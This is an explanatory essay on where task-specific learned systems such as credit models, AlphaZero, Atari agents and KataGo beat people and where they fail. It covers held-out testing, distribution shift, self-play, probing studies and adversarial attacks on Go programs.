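# Task-specific learned systems: where they outperform people and where their competence stops

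## What a task-specific learned system is and what its test scores promise

A task-specific learned system is a computer program trained on data or through practice to do one defined task, such as playing Go or scoring the risk that a borrower will default. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is instead trained on broad data and used for many tasks. A task-specific system can be more accurate than any person at its own task, but how far that accuracy extends depends a good deal on the exact question it was trained to answer.

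A lender can fit a model to records of its past loans, including each applicant's income, credit history and interest rate, and whether the applicant repaid. The model estimates how often similar applicants defaulted. If the lender then enters a lower rate for risky applicants, the model predicts a lower chance of default, but this doesn't show what cutting their rates would do. Lenders set rates partly according to risk, so a low rate in the records is partly a sign of a safe borrower. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020), which covers loans on the online marketplace Prosper, treats default risk as one of the main components of the interest rate. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) reports that credit card borrowers in a higher risk category pay substantially more.

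Suppose safe applicants paid 6% interest and 2 in 100 of them defaulted, while risky applicants paid 14% and 10 in 100 defaulted. A model that uses only the interest rate will predict 2% defaults for anyone at 6%, including risky applicants who are given that rate. Their default rate may well fall, since smaller payments are easier to meet, but nobody can tell by how much from records in which no risky applicant paid 6%. According to *The Causal Learning of Retail Delinquency* (2020), e-commerce lenders observe that the loan amount and interest they choose change how borrowers pay, whatever the borrower's age, income or occupation. Estimating the effect of loan terms on repayment takes an experiment or statistical methods designed for the purpose.

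*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) points out that in models of patients' risk, the coefficient for blood-pressure drugs commonly has the opposite sign to the drugs' causal effect, probably because doctors prescribe them to people whose risk is already high. Forcing the coefficient to its causal value makes the model useful for questions about treatment but less accurate as a predictor.

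### Fitting a program to examples

Training examples are past cases, each pairing an input (what the lender knew about the applicant) with the right output (repaid or defaulted). A loss function gives each prediction a penalty that grows with its distance from the truth. With squared error, a predicted 20% chance of default has a loss of 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if the borrower defaults. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, and training changes those numbers in small steps to reduce the loss.

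When a task has no right answers to copy, a program can learn by reinforcement learning. It acts, receives a score from its environment, and shifts towards the actions that led to high scores. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on the method, describes it as learning from an environment's responses. The Go program AlphaGo learned partly in this way.

Write *f* for the fitted program, (*x*, *y*) for a case and its right answer, and ℓ for the loss. The average loss on a training sample of *n* cases is

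$$\hat R_n(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Developers can compute this number, and training pushes it down. What they care about is the loss on cases they have not seen yet. Let *P* be the training distribution: the range of cases from which the training examples came, together with how often each kind occurs. The expected loss on *P* is

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(f(x),\,y\big)\big]$$

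The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the first quantity "empirical risk" and the second "risk". Nobody can compute risk directly, because nobody has the whole population of cases.

### What a held-out test supports

The training loss is a poor estimate of the expected loss. A program that stored every past applicant in a table would have a training loss of zero but no way to assess a new one. Developers therefore fit the program on one part of their data, often use a second part to choose between versions, and keep another part, the held-out test set, for the final score.

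The test score is a trustworthy estimate of *R<sub>P</sub>*(*f*) if the developers choose and fix *f* before anyone looks at the test cases, and if each test case is an independent draw from *P*. The loss on each case is then a random number with mean *R<sub>P</sub>*(*f*), and the average over many cases settles near that mean. With 10,000 test cases and an error rate of 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.3 percentage points. Nobody needs to understand how the program reaches its outputs, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

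A held-out score on cases from *P* cannot by itself support any claim about performance on another distribution, *Q*. Two programs could give identical outputs on every case that *P* can produce and opposite outputs on every case it cannot. They would get the same held-out score, but if *Q* consists of the cases on which they differ, one could be right every time and the other wrong every time. A claim about *Q* requires either data from *Q* or an assumption about how *Q* relates to *P*.

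*Q* doesn't have to contain anything unusual, either. Suppose a credit model is wrong about 5% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones. On a test set with nine salaried applicants for every self-employed one, its error rate is 7.5%. If the lender opens a branch where the two groups are equally common, the error rate there is 17.5%, even though the model and the applicants within each group are the same as before.

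A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those it trained on. *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024), which deals with programs that sort images of plankton, states that a test score represents performance in the population only if the test data match the population. It adds that they often do not, because researchers collect a test set once while conditions in the sea keep changing. Developers can detect and correct some shifts under suitable assumptions. A later section covers the kinds of shift and what theory can guarantee about them. Transfer is the broader term for keeping competence when the task, the rules, the data source or the setting changes.

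People who know about a system can also cause a shift. In the United States, "credit repair" companies charge a fee to add an applicant, in name only, to a stranger's old and well-kept credit account, so that the stranger's good history enters the applicant's record. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) cites an estimate that one added account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers and 35% of "near-prime" borrowers into a better credit band, though they repay no more reliably than before. In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that its next model would ignore such accounts. After warnings that this might breach a federal rule against credit discrimination, it reduced their weight instead. Ignoring them altogether would have left overall accuracy about the same but lowered it for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own, for whom a shared account is often genuine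 evidence.

### What "better than humans" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

Most often, the claim that a system outperforms people means that it has a higher average score on a fixed test, where the person and the program see the same cases and their errors are counted. As with any held-out test, the result holds only for cases like those in the test. The person also usually gets only the information the program can use, while a loan officer at work, for example, may know things about an applicant that are not in the data.

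Contests provide a different kind of evidence from fixed test sets, because the opponent chooses half the moves and tries to steer play towards the program's weak spots. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, and AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. But a match is only a few games against one person. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that an earlier version of the machine lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, and that the team prepared most heavily in the openings it expected from him (none of that preparation came up in the 1997 games). Rating systems such as Elo combine results from many pairings, so they give a steadier estimate of strength, though still only at one game.

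The claim that matters most to a lender or a hospital is that using the system leads to better outcomes. The best evidence for this is a randomized experiment, and lending has a good one. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied a large American car lender that randomly assigned each loan application to either an automated underwriting system or its human underwriters. About 2 million applications led to some 140,000 loans. The automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative improvement of 6.8%. In the 2025 published version, Jansen and colleagues add that people and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

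Some of the machine's advantage in the experiment probably came from the absence of any incentive to win deals, rather than from better prediction. That part of the advantage would exist whether its rules were learned or written by hand. The lender demanded exceptions and a higher rate for high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, and human underwriters, who were bidding against other lenders, had a reason to favour risky borrowers just under that line. Among loans to these borrowers, those the machine underwrote had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than those humans underwrote.

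The machine charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher than the human underwriters did and still had fewer defaults. The lender randomized who made the decision, and the machine chose borrowers and terms as well as rates. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about the effect of replacing the underwriters. It can't show that higher rates are harmless, because it hardly isolates their effect from the machine's other choices.

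Even a result this good is evidence only about the conditions that produced it. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared automated and human underwriting of American car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Applications were not randomly assigned to the two methods, so she compared loans on either side of the credit-score thresholds at which lenders switch between them, where borrowers are much alike. Before the pandemic, she found no significant difference in performance near those thresholds. After it began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to defaults on loans approved by people. Human underwriters had reduced loan sizes and shortened terms, while the automated systems had not. The finding comes from a single working paper, and interest rates on the automated loans also rose, which Khoei thinks may explain part of the extra defaults. Still, the finding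 is roughly what one would expect from the argument about *P* and *Q*.

### Skill and the acquisition of skill

All three comparisons measure how well a system performs a task. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a test of intelligence should instead measure how efficiently a system gains new skills across a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks lie from that experience. On his account, skill is the output of this process. Suppose two players with the same built-in knowledge reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first learns far more efficiently and is more likely to adapt well if someone changes the rules. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs puzzle benchmarks on Chollet's principles, warns that developers can use unlimited data or built-in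 knowledge to raise a system's skill, which hides how well the system generalizes.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet's benchmarks use abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorization, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. Both objections seem fair, but neither undermines the distinction between skill and learning efficiency. A high score on a fixed task is evidence of skill at that task, and how quickly the system could learn a different one has to be tested separately.

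Plaat observes that when a device does something a human would have to be very clever to do, we assume it will do as well in other domains, because a human would.

Deep Blue shows that a program can be narrow while learning very little from data. It judged a chess position by adding up the values of about 8,000 patterns that its chips could recognize, and it examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches. Campbell and colleagues say that people created or tuned the large majority of those patterns and their weights by hand. Grandmasters compiled its book of about 4,000 opening positions. Data played a smaller part. A summary of 700,000 past games nudged its choice of opening moves, and an automated tool showed that the hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low, so the team raised them before the 1997 match.

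This difference affects how developers find faults. The chips in an earlier machine by the same team could not recognize bishops of opposite colours, a feature that makes a draw much more likely. The engineers knew what was missing and patched it in software, which slowed the machine somewhat. A neural network has no list of features to check, so its developers usually discover a gap like this by running into a case that exposes it.

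## How game-playing programs came to beat the best humans

Programs using hand-written knowledge were good enough to beat the world chess champion in 1997, but in Go they reached only the level of a strong amateur. Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points and try to surround territory, and nobody had found good rules for judging positions. Plaat recalls that before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, Go programs had made no progress for years and experts thought a win over the top players was at least ten years away.

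AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, used two neural networks to choose and judge moves. Its policy network gave every possible move in a position a probability, which the program used to decide which moves to examine first. Its value network estimated who would win. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) explains that DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves and then improved it through self-play, in which a program practises against itself. The paper also introduces AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also learns chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

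### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero combines the two networks into one network with two outputs:

$$(p,v)=f_\theta(s)$$

Here *s* is the position, *θ* is the set of all the network's adjustable numbers, *p* is the list of move probabilities, and *v* is the expected result for the player to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). In a game without draws, a *v* of 0.5 means a 75% chance of winning.

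The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a tree search, which explores possible moves and replies. Each pass of the search starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not examined before. At every step along the way it takes the move *a* with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a)=Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

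*Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions that earlier passes reached through move *a*. *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gave the move before any search, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries over all moves from that position. The constant *c* sets how much weight the search gives to moves it has rarely tried.

Suppose *c* = 1 and *N* = 100, so that √*N* = 10. Three of the available moves look like this (the other 31 tries went to moves left out here):

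| Move | *Q* | *P* | *n* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.4 | 60 | 0.50 + 0.4 × 10/61 ≈ 0.57 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.45 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 + 0.001 × 10/1 = 0.01 |

The search tries B next. A has the better average so far, but B has been tried only nine times, and the network rates it almost as highly as A. If B's average stays at 0.45, its score falls below A's after another 17 tries. The search skips C, whose score would still be only 0.04 after 1,600 tries of other moves. Skipping such moves lets the program look far ahead, since no program could examine every line. But the search can also skip a good move because the network underrates it.

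During training, the developers reduce this risk by mixing random numbers into the probabilities at the start of each search. In AlphaGo Zero, the new *P* is 0.75 times the old one plus 0.25 times a random share, and a few moves usually get most of the total share. If C drew a share of 0.3 while A and B drew nothing, C's score in the example would rise to 0.76, ahead of both.

When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search stores the move probabilities there and passes the value *v* back along the line, updating *Q* and *n* for each move, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. If the line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the exact result instead of an estimate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first paper on AlphaZero, used 800 passes for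 each move in training. After the last pass, the program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. This count is more reliable than *Q*, because a high average may rest on only a few tries.

AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way until it ends. For every position it stores the share of tries that went to each move, *π*(*a*), and the final result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1 for the player to move. Training then adjusts *θ* to reduce the loss

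$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the result. If the network gave a player *v* = 0.2 and that player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalizes move probabilities that differ from the share of tries each move received in the search. Suppose the network gave two moves probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the search spent 70% of its tries on the first and 30% on the second. The term is then about 0.79, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the network's probabilities matched those shares. The last term, weighted by a small constant *λ*, discourages very large values in *θ*, which helps prevent the network from memorizing its examples.

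The updated network goes back into the search, the program plays more games against itself, and the loop repeats. This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network can improve by learning to copy them. A better network then makes the next search stronger. The rules provide a reliable check on the process because every game ends in a real win, loss or draw. No theorem guarantees that a large neural network trained this way will keep improving, and earlier researchers had reported programs that cycled without improving or forgot what they had learned, but AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly.

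Search remained essential even after training. Silver and colleagues rated the finished AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on an Elo scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. Without search, it rated slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui. These ratings come from a tournament among programs, so they measure the gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without search better than they measure where either would rank among people.

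Copying people would not have produced the same strength. The AlphaGo Zero team also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted expert players' moves with 60.4% accuracy, better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

### The match record

Most people remember AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, but the later matches are more informative about the method. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports the final results of AlphaZero's matches against two champion programs, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi.

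| Program | Human games in training? | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Yes | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | Yes | Top professionals, online | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | No | The 2016 AlphaGo | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | No | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | No | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
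| AlphaZero, Go | No | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | Won 61% of games |

The 2018 chess result is better supported than the one in the 2017 paper, which came from 100 games at a fixed one minute per move. In the 2018 match, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the kind of hardware used in its championship. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong book of opening moves. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, but they ran on different kinds of chip, so the ratio isn't a reliable measure of efficiency. In Go, AlphaZero's opponent was much weaker than the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 40 days.

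DeepMind also tested its programs on video games. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), DeepMind's own account of its work on games, begins with a program that learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to score above a standard human baseline on all 57 games of a common Atari test set. That baseline came from a professional games tester and is far below many players' records, so "better than humans" is a weaker claim here than in Go. In 2019 another DeepMind program, AlphaStar, reached the top league of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map.

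The strongest chess programs now combine alpha-beta search with neural networks. AlphaZero's rivals used alpha-beta search, which skips only branches it can prove irrelevant, but in 2017 neural networks were too slow to be worth using with it. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small, fast network to evaluate positions. They later removed the hand-written evaluation but kept alpha-beta search. Stockfish has since won most seasons of the leading computer championship, often ahead of Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that follows AlphaZero's design. In Go, the open-source program KataGo, also trained by self-play, is far stronger than any professional in ordinary games.

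### One method, many separate players

DeepMind used the AlphaZero training method to master chess, shogi and Go, but it trained a separate network for each game. None of the three could play another's game, because each network's inputs and outputs fit only its own. The chess network takes in an 8 × 8 board and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves. The shogi network takes in a 9 × 9 board and chooses among 11,259 encoded moves, while the Go network has 362 move outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing.

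Silver and colleagues used the same network design and nearly the same settings for every game, adjusting only the random exploration and the schedule for training step size. People still had to supply the rules, a way of encoding each board and its moves, and a grid structure for the network that matched the board.

AlphaZero illustrates the distinction between skill and learning efficiency from the previous section. It played 44 million training games of chess, whereas a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. The games took about nine hours because DeepMind ran 5,000 specialized chips at once. For shogi, DeepMind started training again from random weights.

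A single network can learn more than one game. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes IMPALA, a DeepMind system that could learn the 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional tasks. Practice at one game seemed to help it with others. But IMPALA had practised all of those games, so this is evidence that learning carries over between trained tasks, not that the system could play a new game. A later section covers general-purpose models that play games without such training.

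### What games supply that most work does not

The lender in the previous section had no records of risky borrowers at a 6% rate, so it could not tell what effect that rate would have on them. It also could not take back a loan and make it again on different terms to find out. AlphaZero never has this problem, because a game program can play an unusual move, see what follows, then return to the same position and try another. Its training data therefore record the effects of its own choices, including bad ones.

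Learning from simulated games depends on an exact simulator. A computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly and with very little computation, so a simulated game is equivalent to a real one. The robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, quoted in Quanta Magazine, observes that all of the game results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". She adds that simulations of robot arms capture basic physics but miss the details of touch, so even screwing on a bottle cap takes practice with a real arm. With an inexact simulator, a program may become very good at exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

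DeepMind's MuZero learned chess, shogi and Go without being told the rules, and worked out for itself how its moves would change the game. However, its training games still followed the rules exactly, and there was no limit on how many it could play.

The number of practice games matters as much as their accuracy. The car lender in the randomized experiment made about 140,000 loans and then waited years to see which ones borrowers repaid. Self-play can produce that many chess games in a couple of minutes on DeepMind's hardware. It also keeps the difficulty right, because the program always faces an opponent at its own level. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told Quanta that when you make any small discovery, "your opponent immediately uses" it against you.

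Games also have a score that nobody disputes. AlphaZero counted a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and avoid endangering anyone, and its developers must decide how to trade off these aims. Hospitals and banks have similar conflicts, and their most important outcomes may take years to appear. If the score leaves out something that matters, optimizing it better can make the results worse.

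Finally, the rules of chess are the same in the match as in training, which removes one large source of the distribution shift described in the previous section. An opponent can still play in an unfamiliar style, because self-play covers only the kinds of position that the program's own moves lead to. Attackers used this to beat KataGo, and researchers have found that self-play struggles even with the simple counting game Nim. The next section covers both.

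Full information seems less essential to a program's success than a clear goal and unlimited practice, which were available in both poker and StarCraft II. In chess and Go both players see everything, but in 2017 the poker program Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals over 20 days without seeing their cards. StarCraft II was still beyond any program's reach when Quanta's article appeared in 2018, but AlphaStar changed that within two years, so it is risky to treat every difficulty of the real world as a lasting barrier.

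Protein structure prediction is the best-known case of this research reaching beyond games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, named protein folding as a structured problem to which similar techniques might apply. DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted protein structures so well that the work earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Moufarek and Bolton describe AlphaFold as building on the games research. But it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already determined, not by self-play, so it is better evidence for training on good data than for AlphaZero's method.

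DeepMind is now turning to skills that the earlier games did not require. It is working with the makers of EVE Online, an online world that thousands of players have shared for more than twenty years, starting on an offline copy. The skills it hopes to develop there include learning continually without forgetting and planning over weeks or months, neither of which a chess program needs.

François Chollet told Quanta that "humans are not very good at games." People evolved to do other things, and computers are well suited to contests that reward exact calculation many moves ahead. Beating the best human at Go is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than the game's prestige suggests, though it is no less an achievement in Go.

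### What researchers have found inside the networks

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so its network might have judged positions in ways that no player would recognize. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this with probes in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). A probe is a simple formula that predicts a human concept, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen, from the numbers inside one layer of the network. They fitted probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They repeated this for each layer and many stages of training.

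Probes found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Most were hard to detect until about 32,000 of the million training steps, after which the probes' accuracy rose quickly. The network learned the value of the pieces first, and their relative values settled close to those in beginners' books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. Mobility and king safety gained weight later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, reached a similar view by studying games between successive versions. The version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 in all 100 games, and he thought this was mainly because the earlier version misjudged what pieces were worth.

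The programs sometimes acquired this knowledge by a different route from people. Almost all recorded human chess games from before 1800 begin with the same first move, and players gradually adopted others. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and narrowed them to a spread equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In Go, AlphaGo Zero was late to learn "ladders", long chains of threatened captures that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

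Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic chess opening, experts consider two replies for Black about equally good. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs. Two gave one reply a probability of 86–89%, and the other two gave the second reply 89–93%. One network's strong preference may therefore reflect chance in its training, and someone who consulted only that network could not tell whether it did.

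A successful probe shows that the network contains the information in a readable form, but does not prove that the network uses it to choose moves. Probing also finds only concepts that researchers thought to look for. The probes' accuracy typically levelled off about halfway through the network, and most of the patterns the researchers extracted from later layers remain unexplained.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have. They took positions where AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another and looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers that was consistently stronger along the preferred line. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept and illustrated it with positions in which it guided the choice of plan.

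The researchers next tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version about a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

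Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
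| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move left the king exposed, so AlphaZero could give up its queen a few moves later for a lasting advantage. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Players already knew the separate ideas, but combining them in that position was new.

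Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems about right. The grandmasters' scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with only a few puzzles for each. The grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange, patient moves. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, they checked for this kind of general improvement by also training it on random positions, but they made no such comparison with the grandmasters. The study is good evidence that top players can learn from AlphaZero's solutions, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the researchers had extracted.

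## How game-playing competence breaks

Much of the strength of the programs in the previous section comes from practising the game exactly as they would later play it. Researchers have since looked for the limits of that strength by simplifying Atari games that programs had mastered, training attackers to beat one Go program, and applying AlphaZero's method to Nim, a children's game with a known perfect strategy. The programs failed for a different reason each time, so fixing one failure may not help much with the others.

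### Atari programs that learn the wrong cue

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down and try to hit a ball past each other. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The paddle's height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, so a learning program can return the ball by tracking its opponent's paddle.

This is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. It works in ordinary Pong, where the opponent always follows its rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to expose it. Whenever the ball travels towards the learning program, the test freezes the opponent's paddle by overwriting its position in the game's memory. The ball moves as before and the game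 is no harder, but a program that relied on the paddle can no longer use it as a cue. Earlier work cited in the paper found that hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour also lowers such programs' scores.

Inspecting the program would probably not have revealed the problem. Researchers often inspect such programs with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a program's output. For Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily conclude that the program follows the ball.

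Pong is one game in HackAtari, the researchers' collection of more than 224 variations on over 33 Atari games. Earlier tests of this kind often made games harder, so a lower score could mean either a flawed strategy or just a harder game. Most HackAtari variations make the game easier or about as hard as the original. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey, one variation removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill her. A variation of Space Invaders moves the player's shields sideways by one or three pixels, which many people would not notice.

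Blüml and colleagues checked whether people cope with these changes by recruiting players online for 15 games, with one variation of each. The paper reports 128 players in its methods and 134 in its results, with at least eight per game. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. The programs had trained on 200 million frames of each original game, about 39 days of non-stop play at the Atari's 60 frames per second.

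People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also raises the reward for robbing a bank. They fell more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The researchers suggest that the players were tired, or that they had learned safe routes that did not carry over to the new maze, which would mean that people had also overfitted.

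The programs did much worse. IMPALA, the DeepMind method from the previous section, held up best among those that learn directly from the screen, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

These drops are measured against each program's own score on the original game, which was often very high. Across a wider set of 17 games and about 30 variations, IMPALA's average score on the variations was still above the expert human baseline. The study is therefore good evidence that the programs adapt worse than people do, but not that they play the altered games worse than people.

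Some programs in the study first convert the screen into a list of objects with positions, colours and sizes. The most robust of these, called SCoBots, choose their actions with decision trees. Their performance fell by about 20% overall, and by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the object-based programs, but most gameplay changes still did. Object-based methods also need more adaptation to each domain, so they lose part of the appeal of learning from pixels alone.

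The comparison with people has some weaknesses. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations because they expected people to do well on them and most programs had done badly, so 10 out of 15 does not estimate how often a small change would halve IMPALA's score. People also always played the variation last, after more practice, and unlike the programs, they could keep learning while they played it.

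A lower score also doesn't prove that a program used a shortcut. In Pong, the researchers can name the cue and remove it. In Freeway, a program may fail because it never saw a stationary car and so never learned what to do near one. Both are failures of transfer, but removing a misleading cue would fix only the Pong failure. Programs that read medical images also take shortcuts, as a later section describes.

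### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

KataGo, an open-source Go program, proved vulnerable in positions that its self-play rarely reached. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could also feed positions to KataGo's network and see the output, but not the network's weights.

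The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random weights and first faced older, weaker versions of KataGo.

The first successful adversary exploited how a game of Go ends and is scored. The game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are doomed. The adversary left a few doomed stones in KataGo's large territory, waited for KataGo to pass, and then passed as well. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

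The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and found a more serious attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often did not fall until one move before the capture.

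This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, searching with 4,096 visits per move. A visit is one pass of the tree search described in the previous section, and 4,096 visits make KataGo far stronger than any person in ordinary play. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. More search helped, but the network guiding it misjudged the positions the attack relied on.

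The adversary plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they place all players on a single scale. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

People can also carry out the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert according to the paper, studied the adversary's games and then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help, winning more than 90% of the games. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

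Self-play probably didn't expose the weakness because both sides shared it. A player that misjudges rings has no reason to attack one, so it never punishes its opponent for building one. Mathematicians have proved that idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit, but the proof does not cover a large neural network with limited training. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it to analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

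KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the attack already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

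*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. The table gives the attackers' best-documented results against each version.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
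| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
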